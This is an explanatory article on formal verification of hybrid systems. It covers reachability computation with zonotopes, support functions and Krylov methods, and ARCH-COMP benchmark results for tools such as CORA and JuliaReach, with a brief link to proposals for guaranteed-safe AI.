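# How hybrid-system reachability and proof scale with state dimension and nonlinearity

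## What does it mean to verify a hybrid system?

A hybrid system changes both smoothly, as temperatures and positions do, and by sudden switches, as software does. The standard small example is a thermostat with its heater. Larger ones include docking spacecraft, electronic car brakes and aircraft collision-avoidance systems. Verifying a hybrid system means proving that no behaviour allowed by its mathematical model ever enters a state its designers consider unsafe. Simulation cannot prove this, because it follows one behaviour at a time and there are infinitely many.

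Verification tools can now handle some models with more than 100,000 variables but still fail on others with four. The reasons some models are hard to verify also matter for proposals for guaranteed-safe AI, which would need the same kind of proof about a world model, a mathematical description of how an AI system's actions affect its environment.

### A thermostat as a hybrid automaton

A room with a heater, on a day when it is 10 degrees outside, is a simple example of a hybrid system. Its state consists of the temperature x and the heater's mode, off or on. In each mode, a differential equation gives the rate of change of x from its current value. With the heater off, dx/dt = −0.1(x − 10), with time in hours, so the room drifts towards 10 degrees. With the heater on, dx/dt = −0.1(x − 30), so it drifts towards 30. The heater may switch on when x ≤ 18 and off when x ≥ 22, and these conditions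 are called guards. The system cannot stay in the "off" mode below 18 or in the "on" mode above 22, so the heater must switch on when the temperature falls to 18 and off when it rises to 22. The modes, equations and jump rules make up a hybrid automaton. In other models, a jump also changes the continuous variables at once, as when two gear teeth collide and rebound.

The state dimension is the number of continuous variables. The number of uncertain dimensions is the number of independent directions in which the starting state, inputs or parameters are unknown. Both are one here, but they can differ greatly. One standard test model, of heat spreading through a block, has up to a million state variables, one for each grid point, but the only unknown is the starting temperature of the heated corner.

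Suppose the heater is off and the room starts between 20 and 21 degrees. That interval is the initial set. Each starting temperature x₀ gives one trajectory, x(t) = 10 + (x₀ − 10)e^(−0.1t), and the reachable set at time t consists of the temperatures these trajectories reach at that time. After one hour it runs from 19.05 to 19.95 degrees, and after two hours from 18.19 to 19.01. A flowpipe is a sequence of sets that also covers the temperatures reached between these times, for instance 19 to 21 degrees for the whole first hour and 18.1 to 20 for the second. If none of these sets contains an unsafe temperature, the room is safe up to the time horizon, here two hours.

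The coolest trajectory reaches 18 degrees, where the first switch occurs, after about 2 hours 14 minutes, and the warmest reaches it after 3 hours 11 minutes. For nearly an hour, the heater may be on or off, depending on the starting temperature, so the analysis has to follow both possibilities.

### Why tools compute more than the reachable set

The thermostat has a formula for its trajectories, but most models do not. A more basic problem is that no algorithm can decide reachability for all hybrid automata. In *What's decidable about hybrid automata?*, Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998) studied which classes of hybrid automata have decidable reachability. They showed that initialized rectangular automata do. In these, each variable's rate of change lies in a fixed range, and the variable must be reset whenever a jump changes that range. Reachability is also decidable for timed automata,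 which have only clocks that all run at the same speed. Henzinger and colleagues proved that adding even one stopwatch, a clock that the automaton can pause, makes the problem undecidable.

Proofs of this kind typically show that the automaton can simulate a computer. A clock reading of 1/2ⁿ can stand for the number n, so that halving the reading adds one and doubling it subtracts one. An automaton that can do both can imitate any program that works with counters, and the program halts exactly when the automaton reaches a particular state. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts, so none can decide reachability for every such automaton.

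When verification is undecidable for a class of automata, no method can always terminate with the right answer on every automaton in the class, but a method can still succeed on many of them. In *Hybrid Automata*, Alur, Courcoubetis and colleagues gave early semidecision procedures, which may run forever, for automata whose variables change at constant rates. Most current tools instead fix a time horizon and compute an over-approximation, a set guaranteed to contain every state reachable within that time and perhaps others.

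Such a method is sound, meaning that whenever it answers "safe", the given model is safe. If the larger set misses the unsafe region, so does the true set. If the larger set touches the unsafe region, the result is inconclusive, because the system may never reach any state in the overlap. Soundness also depends on what counts as a behaviour. Some tools work in discrete time, checking safety only at fixed instants and holding inputs constant in between. Althoff, Bak and colleagues (2019) note in *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report* that neither the discrete-time nor the continuous-time set of behaviours contains the other, although the results look similar when the time steps are small.

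### Error of the method, spread of the system

A computed set can grow because of over-approximation error, which is the excess over the true reachable set, or because of true spread, which is the growth of the exact set. A better algorithm can reduce the error. In the thermostat, the exact interval shrinks from a width of 1 degree to 0.82 in two hours. Under the equation dx/dt = x, an interval grows by a factor of e per unit of time, so an uncertainty of 0.01 becomes 1.48 after five units. No algorithm can remove this growth, and cutting the initial set into pieces does not help because the pieces together spread just as far.

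A chemistry benchmark isolates the error. The Robertson reaction system has three concentrations that always sum to one, and the benchmark starts from a single known point, so the exact sum has no spread and any width a tool computes for it is error. Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues (2021), in *ARCH-COMP21 Category Report*, ran five tools on three versions of the benchmark. Four finished, with final widths for the sum between about a billionth and a thousandth. In the fifth, Kaa, the sets grew explosively within the first two of forty time units and the computation crashed.

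One source of such error is the wrapping effect. Under dx/dt = −y and dy/dt = x, every point circles the origin. If the initial set is an upright square centred on the origin, the true set rotates without changing size. A tool that stores every set as an upright box has to put a new box around the tilted square after each step. If each step is a 45-degree turn, the first new box is as wide as the square's diagonal, √2 times the old side. The next step rotates this whole box, including its empty corners, and encloses it again. After eight steps, a full turn, the side has grown by a factor of (√2)⁸ = 16.

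Shorter steps make this worse, although they usually reduce numerical error. A step through a small angle θ multiplies the box's side by cos θ + sin θ, and a full turn takes 2π/θ steps. Steps of 15 degrees give a factor of about 130 per turn, and steps of one degree about 480. Since cos θ + sin θ is close to 1 + θ for small angles, the factor per turn approaches e^(2π), about 535, as the steps shrink. At that rate, the box is more than 10²⁷ times too wide after ten turns, although the set it encloses has not grown.

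The remedy is to stop re-enclosing the sets, or to use shapes that can tilt with the motion, such as zonotopes. For a vibrating beam under a varying load, CORA ran an algorithm that Althoff, Forets and colleagues (2022) call "wrapping-free" in *ARCH-COMP22 Category Report*. Nonlinear motion also bends sets, so straight-edged shapes no longer fit exactly, however they tilt.

### Two routes to a proof

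Set computation builds the flowpipe one short time step at a time. At each step, it encloses all states the system can pass through and checks whether that set overlaps the unsafe region. Where the set meets a guard, the method intersects the two, applies the jump and continues in the new mode. The resulting proof covers one initial set and one time horizon. For nonlinear systems, Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe these techniques as very sensitive to the form of the dynamics and the size of the initial set, which is one reason most of the tools have so many settings.

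Deductive proof looks for an invariant, a property that stays true once it is true, instead of following the system through time. For the thermostat, "between 18 and 22 degrees" is an invariant because at 18 the heater is on and the room warms by 1.2 degrees an hour, and at 22 the heater is off and the room cools at the same rate. Those two checks cover every starting temperature in the range and all future time. The theorem prover KeYmaera X works this way. On the Robertson system, it proved in 0.2 seconds that the sum of the three variables stays exactly constant, with a single proof for all three versions. The set-based tools needed between 25 seconds and nearly two hours per version. The proof is short because the three rates of change add to zero. The tool PRoTECT instead searches for a barrier certificate, a function with a level set that separates the initial states from the unsafe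 ones and that no trajectory can cross. Both approaches depend on finding a suitable property, and a simple one may not exist.

### Four tools for computing sets

Much of the published evidence on scale comes from SpaceEx, Flow*, CORA and JuliaReach.

SpaceEx, which Goran Frehse entered in the competitions, handles automata whose dynamics are linear plus a constant in each mode. It encloses the reachable states in polyhedra whose faces point in directions the user chooses, and adapts its time step to keep the error in each direction below a given value. It uses support functions, which give how far a set extends in a direction. Its file format has become a common format that other tools read.

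Flow* handles both linear and nonlinear systems using Taylor models, which are polynomials with an interval that bounds their error. Its flowpipes for linear systems do not depend on the initial set, so a user can compute one and reuse it for different initial sets. Flow* treats every real number as an interval to capture rounding errors. According to Althoff, Bak and colleagues (2018), in *ARCH-COMP18 Category Report*, this sometimes made the computation unstable on large matrices, and Flow*'s developer left out the rounding errors in some matrix products for a 270-variable model of a space station module.

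CORA is a MATLAB toolbox from Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich. It offers many set representations, notably zonotopes, and handles linear, nonlinear and hybrid systems as well as neural networks. As of 2021 it ignored rounding errors, so its guarantees strictly held only for exact arithmetic. Its developers considered these errors usually negligible for a tool meant for quick prototyping.

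JuliaReach is a suite of Julia libraries written by Marcelo Forets, Christian Schilling and others. It uses support functions and zonotopes for linear systems, and Taylor models with interval arithmetic for nonlinear ones. It could handle only linear systems without switching in 2018, and added support for hybrid and nonlinear models a year later.

### The ARCH competition

All four tools have competed in ARCH-COMP, the yearly "friendly competition" of a workshop on applied verification for continuous and hybrid systems. Only CORA and JuliaReach still enter under their own names. In 2026 the competition had seven categories: linear dynamics, nonlinear dynamics, piecewise constant dynamics, neural-network controllers, stochastic models, theorem proving, and falsification, which is the search for violations. The organisers of the main set-computation categories do not rank the tools. The participants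 choose the benchmarks by discussion, and according to the reports, the compromises they reach may favour some tools over others.

Comparing run times has become easier. In 2018 and 2019, developers in the linear category timed their tools on their own computers. By 2021, that category used one type of rented cloud machine, but in the nonlinear category DynIbex still ran on a laptop, and its times included compiling the program and drawing the figures. In 2026, authors uploaded their tools in containers to a single 64-core server. Holzinger and Ladner (2026), in *ARCH-COMP’26 Repeatability Evaluation Report*, found all eleven entries they checked repeatable. This means that the programs ran again and produced their results on independent hardware, not that anyone has proved them correct. The entries came from the linear, nonlinear and neural-network categories. The check included none from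 the other four categories, and it also left out KeYmaera X's nonlinear entry.

The larger reservation is that developers know nearly all the benchmarks in advance and tune their tools to each. For the beam model alone, JuliaReach's developers used six different step sizes, the largest 7,000 times the smallest. Althoff, Forets and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* that most users have neither the knowledge nor the time for such tuning. The linear category therefore now includes random problems that the server generates and the developers have not seen.

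With tuned settings, JuliaReach verified the 2,000-variable beam under a constant load in under four seconds. But Althoff, Carraro and colleagues (2026) found in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* that it solved none of that year's unseen problems with 500 variables or more, while CORA's automatic algorithms solved all six, up to 5,000 variables. Tuning is not the only difference between the two tests, because the beam starts from one known state and the random systems start from a box of states. Size also predicts difficulty poorly. CORA needed 37 seconds for the problem with 100 variables but 8 seconds for the one with 500, and a year earlier JuliaReach had failed at 50 and 100 variables but succeeded at 500 and 1,000.

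### Who still takes part

Fewer tools now enter the linear category. The 2018 report counts nine tools but names ten, including a port of CORA's basic algorithm to SpaceEx and two versions of a tool called Hylaa. Seven took part in 2019, and the *ARCH-COMP20 Category Report* (2020) lists eight. Only CORA, HyDRA, JuliaReach and SpaceEx took part in 2021, and only CORA and JuliaReach in 2022. A new tool, Verse, joined them for the *ARCH-COMP23 Category Report* (2023), but CORA and JuliaReach were again the only entrants in 2025 and 2026. Some of the others moved to different categories. For example, EasyChair's *ARCH26* (2026) lists XSpeed among the 2026 entrants for piecewise constant dynamics.

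SpaceEx last entered the linear category in 2021 (Althoff, Ábrahám and colleagues, 2021, *ARCH-COMP21 Category Report*). The competition's website still listed it as a linear participant in April 2022, although it did not compete that year. Flow* last entered the linear category in 2018 and the nonlinear category, under its own name, in 2020 (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2020, *ARCH-COMP20 Category Report*). It was "not able to participate" in 2021 and has not returned. However, CROWN-Reach, a tool for neural-network controllers, still uses the Flow* library to compute the motion of the physical system (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*).

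The published competition figures for SpaceEx and Flow* are five to eight years old. Any comparison with CORA's 2026 figures therefore reflects a faster server and more years of tuning as well as better algorithms. Small differences between consecutive years also mean little. CORA took 9.3 seconds on the 1,000-variable heat model in 2021 and 12 seconds in 2022, with the same algorithm, step size and type of machine.

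A missing result can also reflect a tool's implementation rather than the limits of its method. KeYmaera X has no time for the 2026 traffic benchmark because its developers introduced a bug when they ported the program to a new version of its programming language. SpaceEx was previously limited to about 500 variables on the heat model because it stored and exponentiated the full system matrix. In the same 2021 competition, JuliaReach handled 125,000 variables in discrete time, also using support functions but computing only the parts of the matrix exponential it needed.

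## How can linear systems with 100,000 variables be verified?

Linear systems have a solution formula that works for whole sets of states, and a safety check usually needs only a small part of it. JuliaReach could therefore leave out most of the matrix exponential.

A linear system obeys dx/dt = Ax + Bu, where x is the vector of the n state variables and u is a vector of inputs, such as an engine torque or a gust of wind. The matrices A and B set how strongly each variable and each input affects each rate of change. The thermostat with its heater off is a one-variable example, with A = −0.1 and a constant input of 1.

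For one variable without inputs, dx/dt = ax has the solution x(t) = e^(at)x(0). For n variables it is x(t) = e^(At)x(0), where the matrix exponential e^(At) is the n-by-n matrix I + At + (At)²/2! + (At)³/3! + … and I is the identity matrix. Inputs add a second term:

x(t) = e^(At)x(0) + ∫₀ᵗ e^(A(t−s))Bu(s) ds

The integral adds up the effect of the input at every earlier moment s, carried forward for the remaining time t − s. Because the two terms are added, a tool can compute the effects of the initial set and the inputs separately.

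*Scalable Reachability Analysis of Linear Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation* (Bjørn, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard way to apply this formula to sets. The tool picks a time step δ and multiplies the initial set by e^(Aδ) to get its position one step later. It encloses both sets in one convex set, then enlarges that set to allow for inputs and the curvature of the trajectories, so that it covers all times from 0 to δ. To cover later steps, the tool repeatedly multiplies by e^(Aδ) and adds the effect of the inputs each time. The curvature allowance, which discrete-time tools don't need, shrinks roughly with δ², so halving the step cuts it to about a quarter but doubles the number of steps.

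The user usually chooses the step size. The algorithm of Bjørn and colleagues instead takes the largest step that still proves safety, and goes back to a smaller one if the set touches the unsafe region. It needs e^(Aδ) for several step sizes but computes it directly only for the smallest, since squaring e^(Aδ) gives the matrix for a step twice as long. However, each new safety property needs a new run.

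### Zonotopes

All this requires sets that take little memory to store and little computation to multiply by a matrix. Grids are unsuitable because grid methods scale exponentially with the state dimension (Wetzlinger, Kochdumper and colleagues, 2023). With ten grid points per variable, 100 variables give 10¹⁰⁰ points. Listing corners is little better, since a box in 100 dimensions has about 10³⁰ of them.

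A zonotope needs far fewer numbers. It is defined by a centre c and generators g₁, …, gₚ, and contains every point c + α₁g₁ + … + αₚgₚ in which each α lies between −1 and 1. The 100-dimensional box needs only 100 generators, one per dimension. A tool can multiply a zonotope by a matrix exactly by multiplying the centre and each generator by that matrix.

The rotating system dx/dt = −y, dy/dt = x shows the benefit. Its matrix exponential is a rotation through the angle t. An upright square has the generators (1, 0) and (0, 1). A 45-degree turn takes them to about (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and the rotated generators describe the tilted square exactly. Eight such turns bring back the original square, without the growth that upright boxes caused.

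Inputs cause the difficulty. Adding their effect means taking a Minkowski sum, the set of all sums of a point from one set and a point from the other. This is easy for zonotopes, because the new centre is the sum of the two centres and the new generators are those of both zonotopes. But the number of generators grows at every step. With 100 variables, a box as the initial set and five new generators per step, the zonotope has 5,100 generators after 1,000 steps.

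Tools therefore use order reduction, which replaces a zonotope with a slightly larger one that has fewer generators. *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* (Wetzlinger, Kochdumper and colleagues, 2022) uses Antoine Girard's method, which scores each generator by the sum of its absolute entries minus the largest of them. Generators that are short or nearly parallel to an axis score low, and the method replaces the lowest-scoring ones with a box that encloses the set they generate. For example, among the generators (4, 1), (1, 3), (0.2, 0.1), (0.1, −0.3) and (−0.1, 0.1), the last three score lowest. Their absolute entries add up to 0.4 in the first coordinate and 0.5 in the second, so (0.4, 0) and (0, 0.5) replace them, leaving four generators.

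This box is an over-approximation, and if the tool multiplied it by e^(Aδ) and boxed it again at each step, the wrapping effect would return. The wrapping-free method avoids this by computing e^(At) times the initial set for each time t. It also keeps a running total of the input effects, which it reduces but never multiplies by a matrix again. Errors then add up without amplifying each other, but the method needs more computation.

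### Support functions

A safety check rarely needs the whole reachable set. If the unsafe region is x₇ ≥ 5, the check needs only the maximum of x₇ at each step. The support function gives such maxima. For a set X and a direction d, ρ_X(d) is the largest value of d·x over all points x in X. For a zonotope with center c and generators g₁, …, gₚ, it is d·c + |d·g₁| + … + |d·gₚ|.

Its value for large systems comes from the identity

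ρ_MX(d) = ρ_X(Mᵀd),

where MX is the set X after multiplication by the matrix M, and Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns swapped. The identity holds because d·(Mx) = (Mᵀd)·x. With M = e^(At), it means that a tool need not move the set at all. It can turn the direction d instead and measure the initial set in the new direction.

To find how far right the square reaches after rotating 45 degrees, we start with the direction d = (1, 0). The transposed matrix turns it into (0.71, −0.71), and the original square extends 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41 in that direction. This is correct because a corner of the tilted square now points right, √2 from the centre. Minkowski sums are also easy to compute, because ρ for the sum of two sets is the sum of their ρ values. Each step's inputs add one number, whereas a zonotope would gain several generators, so no order reduction is needed.

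SpaceEx built on this idea. *Numerical Verification of Affine Systems with up to a Billion Dimensions* (Bak, Tran and Johnson, 2018) reports that the state of the art was around a hundred variables in 2011, when SpaceEx appeared. Bak, Tran and Johnson later ran SpaceEx on copies of a 28-variable helicopter model, one of its original examples. It handled 20 copies, or 560 variables, in 17 minutes and crashed on anything larger.

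*Reach Set Approximation through Decomposition with Low-dimensional Sets and High-dimensional Matrices* (Bogomolov, Forets and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar limit on a collection of engineering models. SpaceEx handled a beam with 384 variables but crashed on a circuit with 578. On the beam, SpaceEx took five and a half minutes to bound one variable and ten and a half hours to bound all of them, so checking only a few directions can save a lot of time.

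### Small sets, large matrices

Bogomolov and colleagues also noticed that ordinary software could multiply matrices with tens of thousands of rows, while set computations stalled at a few hundred dimensions. Their method, block decomposition, uses the full matrix but splits the sets into low-dimensional pieces. It projects the initial set onto variables 1 and 2, then 3 and 4, and so on, producing n/2 two-dimensional sets. It then divides the matrix exponential into matching 2-by-2 blocks. To find the possible values of variables 1 and 2 at a later time, it multiplies each two-dimensional set by its block in the first row and takes the Minkowski sum of the results. If the property involves only x₁, the method skips all the other rows of blocks.

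The pieces are two-dimensional because it is easy to approximate a convex set precisely with a polygon. An approximation with relative error ε can take on the order of 1/ε^(n−1) directions in n dimensions, but only 1/√ε in the plane. Ignoring constant factors, an error of 1% can take 10¹⁸ directions in ten dimensions, but only 10 in the plane.

Splitting the set into pieces loses the relations between them. For example, if x₁ and x₃ are always equal and lie between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but once they are in separate pieces, the method can only bound it between −1 and 1. The loss was moderate in most of the tests. On the models that SpaceEx could also handle, the new bounds were at most 22% wider than SpaceEx's, except on one model, where they were 82% wider. In continuous time, the method verified a circuit with 10,913 variables in under seven minutes, but it failed on two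 much smaller models, with 270 and 1,006 variables, whose properties combined half or all of the variables.

On the large circuit, preparing the first step, which includes computing the matrix exponential, took 98% of the time. To handle much larger systems, a tool has to avoid computing that matrix.

### Krylov subspaces

In large physical models, A is usually sparse, meaning that most of its entries are zero. In a model of heat spreading through a block, each point exchanges heat only with its six neighbours, so each row of A has about seven nonzero entries. But e^(At) is dense, because after any length of time every point has affected every other. For a million variables it has 10¹² entries, which take up 8 terabytes at 8 bytes each. Extrapolating from smaller cases, Bak and colleagues estimated that standard software would need over a year to compute one such matrix for ten million variables.

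Most of these entries do not affect the answer. Suppose the initial states vary in i independent directions, the columns of a matrix E, and the property depends on o output directions, the rows of a matrix C. The safety check then needs only the o × i matrix Ce^(At)E. In the heat model, only one starting temperature is unknown and the property depends on the temperature at only one point, so the check needs a single number per time step instead of the 8 terabytes.

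It is enough for the product of o and i to be manageable. In 800 megabytes, a tool can store either the full matrix exponential for 10,000 variables or, if the property has at most 100 output directions, the small matrix for a million variables that are all uncertain.

A tool can compute the small matrix without the large one because e^(At)v is the state that the system reaches at time t from the state v. The tool can simulate the system once from each column of E to get e^(At)E, or simulate the transposed system dx/dt = Aᵀx once from each row of C to get Ce^(At). It uses whichever method needs fewer simulations.

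Krylov methods make each simulation fast. They start from v and compute Av, A(Av) and so on up to Aᵏ⁻¹v, which requires only multiplying a sparse matrix by a vector. These vectors span the Krylov subspace, which contains the first k terms of the series for e^(At)v. A procedure called the Arnoldi iteration turns them into k perpendicular unit vectors, the columns of a matrix V. It also produces a small k-by-k matrix H, which describes how A acts within the subspace. Then

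e^(At)v ≈ ‖v‖ V e^(Ht) e₁,

where ‖v‖ is the length of v and e₁ is the vector (1, 0, …, 0). The only exponential left is that of the small matrix H, and the same V and H work for every time t. Each starting vector has its own subspace, so this differs from model order reduction, which replaces the whole system by one smaller model.

*Reachability Analysis of Large-Scale Affine Systems Using Low-Dimensional Polytopes* (2006) used Krylov subspaces when "large-scale" meant more than 100 variables. One obstacle to handling larger systems was knowing how large k must be. A classical formula bounds the error before the computation starts, but for the million-variable heat model at time 50, that bound is about 10^16,182,319 even if k is a million. Bak and colleagues used a newer bound that the program computes from H as it runs. This bound fell below one millionth at k = 544.

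### A billion variables

Their largest test was this heat model on finer and finer grids. A cube is insulated on all sides but one, where it loses heat. One corner region starts at a single unknown temperature between 0.9 and 1.1, and the rest starts at 0. The task is to find how hot the centre can get within 20 time units, checking its temperature at 1,000 instants. A grid of 1,000 by 1,000 by 1,000 points gives a billion state variables.

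At that size, storing all 5,932 Krylov vectors that the computation needed would take 46 terabytes. But the heat model's matrix, A, is symmetric, and the Lanczos iteration, a shorter procedure for such matrices, can compute each vector from only the previous two. Bak and colleagues modified it to record each vector's contribution to the centre temperature and then discard the vector. The program ran on a rented machine with 160 gigabytes of memory, of which the entries of A alone took 56.

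The billion-variable run took about 30 hours. A table in the paper lists shorter times, including 7.4 seconds for a million variables, 46 minutes for 125 million, and 13 hours 26 minutes for a billion. However, those runs used smaller subspaces. The one for the billion-variable model had 3,597 dimensions, but according to the text, the model needs 5,932 for sufficient accuracy.

This result is numerical and in discrete time, not a validated enclosure. The program uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic with a target error of 10⁻⁶, so it does not bound its rounding errors, and it does not cover the times between its 1,000 instants. Bak and colleagues chose this kind of guarantee because they considered validated methods infeasible at such sizes. They checked the accuracy on a circuit with about 10,900 variables, where an independent simulation of an unsafe trajectory agreed to within a relative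 error of 10⁻⁸.

The extra variables make the model of the block more accurate. With 8,000 grid points, the highest possible centre temperature is 0.0172, almost twice the 0.0088 that the billion-point grid gives. Even a correct proof about the coarser model would therefore give the wrong temperature for the real block.

The helicopter model had many more uncertain initial values, because eight variables of each helicopter could start anywhere in an interval. The property concerned a single average over all the helicopters. With 2.7 million helicopters, the model had 76 million variables, almost 22 million of them initially uncertain, and the program still finished in 79 minutes. A large number of uncertain initial values therefore does not in itself prevent verification when the system is linear and the property depends on only one direction in the state space.

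### The 2026 competition

ARCH-COMP asks for more than this in one respect, since its main results must hold at all times and not only at chosen instants. Its Heat3D benchmark is the same heat model with twice the time horizon. Tools must show that the centre cannot get more than a small margin, such as 0.0001, hotter than the known maximum. These are the largest continuous-time results that Althoff and colleagues report for 2026, on models without switching:

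| Benchmark | State variables | What is uncertain | Time horizon | CORA | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat3D | 1,000 | one starting temperature | 40 | 3.0 s | 2.6 s |
| Heat3D | 8,000 | one starting temperature | 40 | 22 s | no result |
| Heat3D | 125,000 | one starting temperature | 40 | 1,193 s | no result |
| Heat3D | 1,000,000 | one starting temperature | 40 | no result | no result |
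| Beam, constant load | 2,000 | one load | 0.01 | 37 s | 3.7 s |
| Beam, varying load | 2,000 | one load, at every moment | 0.01 | 68 s | 869 s |
| Random | 2,500 | box of initial states, five inputs | bounded | 46 s | no result |
| Random | 5,000 | box of initial states, five inputs | bounded | 27 s | no result |

In 2025, Althoff and colleagues reported that CORA took 2,447 seconds on a model with 125,000 variables. That time has since halved. CORA's developers have since replaced a Krylov method based on zonotopes with one that uses support functions. A faster computer is unlikely to explain the speedup, because JuliaReach's discrete-time run on the same model barely changed, from 3,217 to 3,180 seconds.

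Bak and colleagues' program is much faster still. Using discrete rather than continuous time does not explain the whole difference, since JuliaReach's discrete-time run was slower than CORA's continuous-time one. Their program also fully exploits the symmetric matrix and the single output, and reuses one Krylov subspace for all 1,000 instants.

The clamped beam shows the effect of inputs. The beam is fixed at one end and starts at rest, and a load between 9,900 and 10,100 pulls on the other end. Tools must show that the velocity at a point 70% of the way along stays below 76. If the load is unknown but constant, it acts like one more state variable that never changes, so there is one uncertain dimension. If the load can vary freely within its range, there is a new unknown at every moment, and the resulting vibrations die away slowly because the beam has very little damping.

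The varying load less than doubled CORA's running time but increased JuliaReach's more than 200-fold. JuliaReach had to shrink its step size from 9 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹, so it took ten million steps instead of about 11,000. In discrete time, where the load changes only at fixed instants, its running time rose only from 2.2 to 6.5 seconds. Most of the extra time therefore came from accounting for how the load might change between those instants.

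### Why Heat3D is easier than its size suggests

Heat3D's equations are linear and everything outside the heated corner starts at 0, so doubling the corner's initial temperature doubles the temperature everywhere. Let h(t) be the centre's temperature when the corner starts at exactly 1. Since the corner can start anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1, the reachable set for the centre at time t is the interval from 0.9h(t) to 1.1h(t). In the million-variable version, the highest reachable temperature is 0.01005, so h peaks at about 0.0091, and at that moment the centre is between 0.0082 and 0.01005. One sufficiently accurate simulation is enough to find these intervals, despite the million state variables, because the corner's initial temperature is the only uncertain quantity.

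Other features of the problem make verification easier. The property concerns only one point, and the matrix is sparse, with fewer than 900,000 nonzero entries for 125,000 variables, where a dense one would have 16 billion. Heat evens out over time, so small errors tend to fade. The system has no mode switches, so the tool never has to intersect a set with a guard.

If all 125,000 starting temperatures were unknown, a zonotope would need 125,000 generators with 125,000 entries each, which would take 125 gigabytes. The single generator it needs now takes one megabyte. A support function would avoid most of this extra memory if the property still concerned only the centre. If the property concerned every point, Ce^(At)E would be as large as the full matrix exponential.

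The random benchmarks are closer to this harder case because they start from a box with an interval for every variable. Their generator also places the unsafe sets at the edge of a slightly enlarged reachable set, so a loose over-approximation fails. CORA solved a random system with 5,000 variables in 27 seconds, which is strong evidence that the method does not depend on having only one unknown. However, this system, the largest of the random benchmarks, is 25 times smaller than the largest Heat3D model that CORA solved. The random systems are also strongly damped. The real parts of their eigenvalues, which set the rates of growth or decay, lie between −5 and −1, so the effect of the initial uncertainty eventually shrinks at least about as fast as e^(−t).

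Althoff (2017), in *Reachability Analysis of Large Linear Systems with Uncertain Inputs*, modelled the Roosevelt Lake Bridge in Arizona with 5,040 variables, under wind and traffic loads that could vary arbitrarily within bounds. CORA bounded every variable, not just a few outputs, and added a proven bound on the Krylov error. The method runs a separate Krylov computation for each generator. With 120-dimensional subspaces, each time step took 54 seconds on a laptop, compared with 489 seconds for the older method. But steel vibrates so fast that each step could cover only a ten-millionth of a second. Computing the reachable set for a ten-thousandth of a second of motion took about 15 hours, as long as 443 ordinary simulations, and a full second would take 17 years at the same rate.

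## Why do mode switches make small systems hard?

None of the very large linear models above switches modes. When a system does switch, each solution formula holds only until the next switch, and different states in a set usually reach the guard at different times. *Efficient reachability analysis of parametric linear hybrid systems with time-triggered transitions* (Forets, Freire and Schilling, 2020) describes reachability as "essentially solved" for linear systems without switches and much harder for those with them. The competition's linear models with switching have at most 51 state variables, and one of the two tools fails on a model with only four.

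### What happens at a guard

In the thermostat example, the first switch can come at any time in a 57-minute window. If a tool uses one-minute time steps, nearly 60 consecutive sets of the flowpipe touch the guard. For each set, the tool must find the part that satisfies the guard, enclose that part in a shape it can store, and apply the jump. It can then follow each piece separately or merge the pieces.

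Merging the pieces adds no unreachable states here, because every trajectory switches at exactly 18 degrees. But if the model also included wall temperature, the pieces would have the same air temperature and different wall temperatures, and merging them could add combinations that never occur.

Intersecting a zonotope with a guard is also a problem. A zonotope is symmetric about its centre, but what remains after a guard cuts off a corner usually is not, so it is no longer a zonotope. To compute the intersection exactly, a tool first has to list the zonotope's faces, and their number grows quickly, as *Reachability analysis of linear hybrid systems via block decomposition* (Bogomolov, Forets and colleagues, 2019) points out. A zonotope with 20 generators in ten dimensions can have more than 300,000 faces. Tools therefore usually enclose the intersection in a simpler shape, and the error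 becomes part of the initial set for the next mode.

### Many cases or one large set

Following every piece separately avoids merging errors, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially. If a system passes k branchings, each with two possible outcomes whatever happened before, there are 2ᵏ cases to follow. Ten branchings give 1,024 cases, and 30 give more than a billion. Guards can be worse, since one crossing may produce many pieces. If each piece splits into ten at every jump, five jumps give 100,000 flowpipes.

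Merging keeps the number of cases down but adds states between the pieces. Suppose a car can pass an obstacle on either side, so its sideways position is between −2 and −1 metres or between 1 and 2. The smallest interval that contains both ranges is −2 to 2, which includes the obstacle at 0, so the tool cannot prove safety even though every trajectory is safe. Convex shapes in more dimensions have the same problem, because a convex set that contains two points also contains the line segment between them. As Maler (2014) explains in *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems*, tools therefore generally store a reachable set as a list of convex sets. At a guard, they can compromise by merging the pieces into a few groups.

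Some newer set representations store many cases in one object. *Hybrid zonotopes* (2021) adds factors that can take only two values. N of these factors can describe a union of up to 2ᴺ convex sets, while the size of the description grows only linearly. However, checking whether such a set intersects an unsafe region is a mixed-integer problem, which can still take exponential time.

Huang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Reachability Analysis for Linear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Polynomial Zonotopes*, instead avoid having many pieces to merge by treating time as one more uncertain factor and describing the whole flowpipe as a single curved set, which meets the guard only once. They demonstrated this on a three-variable system over five seconds. This again makes the later checks harder, because deciding whether such a set intersects another is NP-complete, meaning no known algorithm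 is fast in every case.

### The linear benchmarks

The 2026 results from Althoff and colleagues show how much the kind of switching matters. All the models are linear in each mode, and the results cover all times up to the horizon. The platoon's limits are explained below.

| Benchmark | State variables | What is uncertain | Switching | Time horizon | CORA | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
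| Gearbox | 4 | two starting positions | when gears collide | 0.2 s | 2.3 s | 2.9 s |
| Powertrain | 51 | one direction | at a gap between parts | 2 s | 227 s | 0.009 s |
| Brake | 4 and a clock | nothing | 1,001 timed jumps | 0.1 s | 23 s | 0.10 s |
| Brake with jitter | 4 and a clock | jump times | 1,001 timed jumps | 0.1 s | 32 s | 0.17 s |
| Platoon, −42 m | 9 | leader's acceleration | at fixed times | 20 s | 3.1 s | 0.05 s |
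| Platoon, −42 m | 9 | leader's acceleration, switching times | at any time | 20 s | 25 s | 180 s |
| Platoon, −50 m | 9 | leader's acceleration, switching times | within time windows | unlimited | 162 s | no result |

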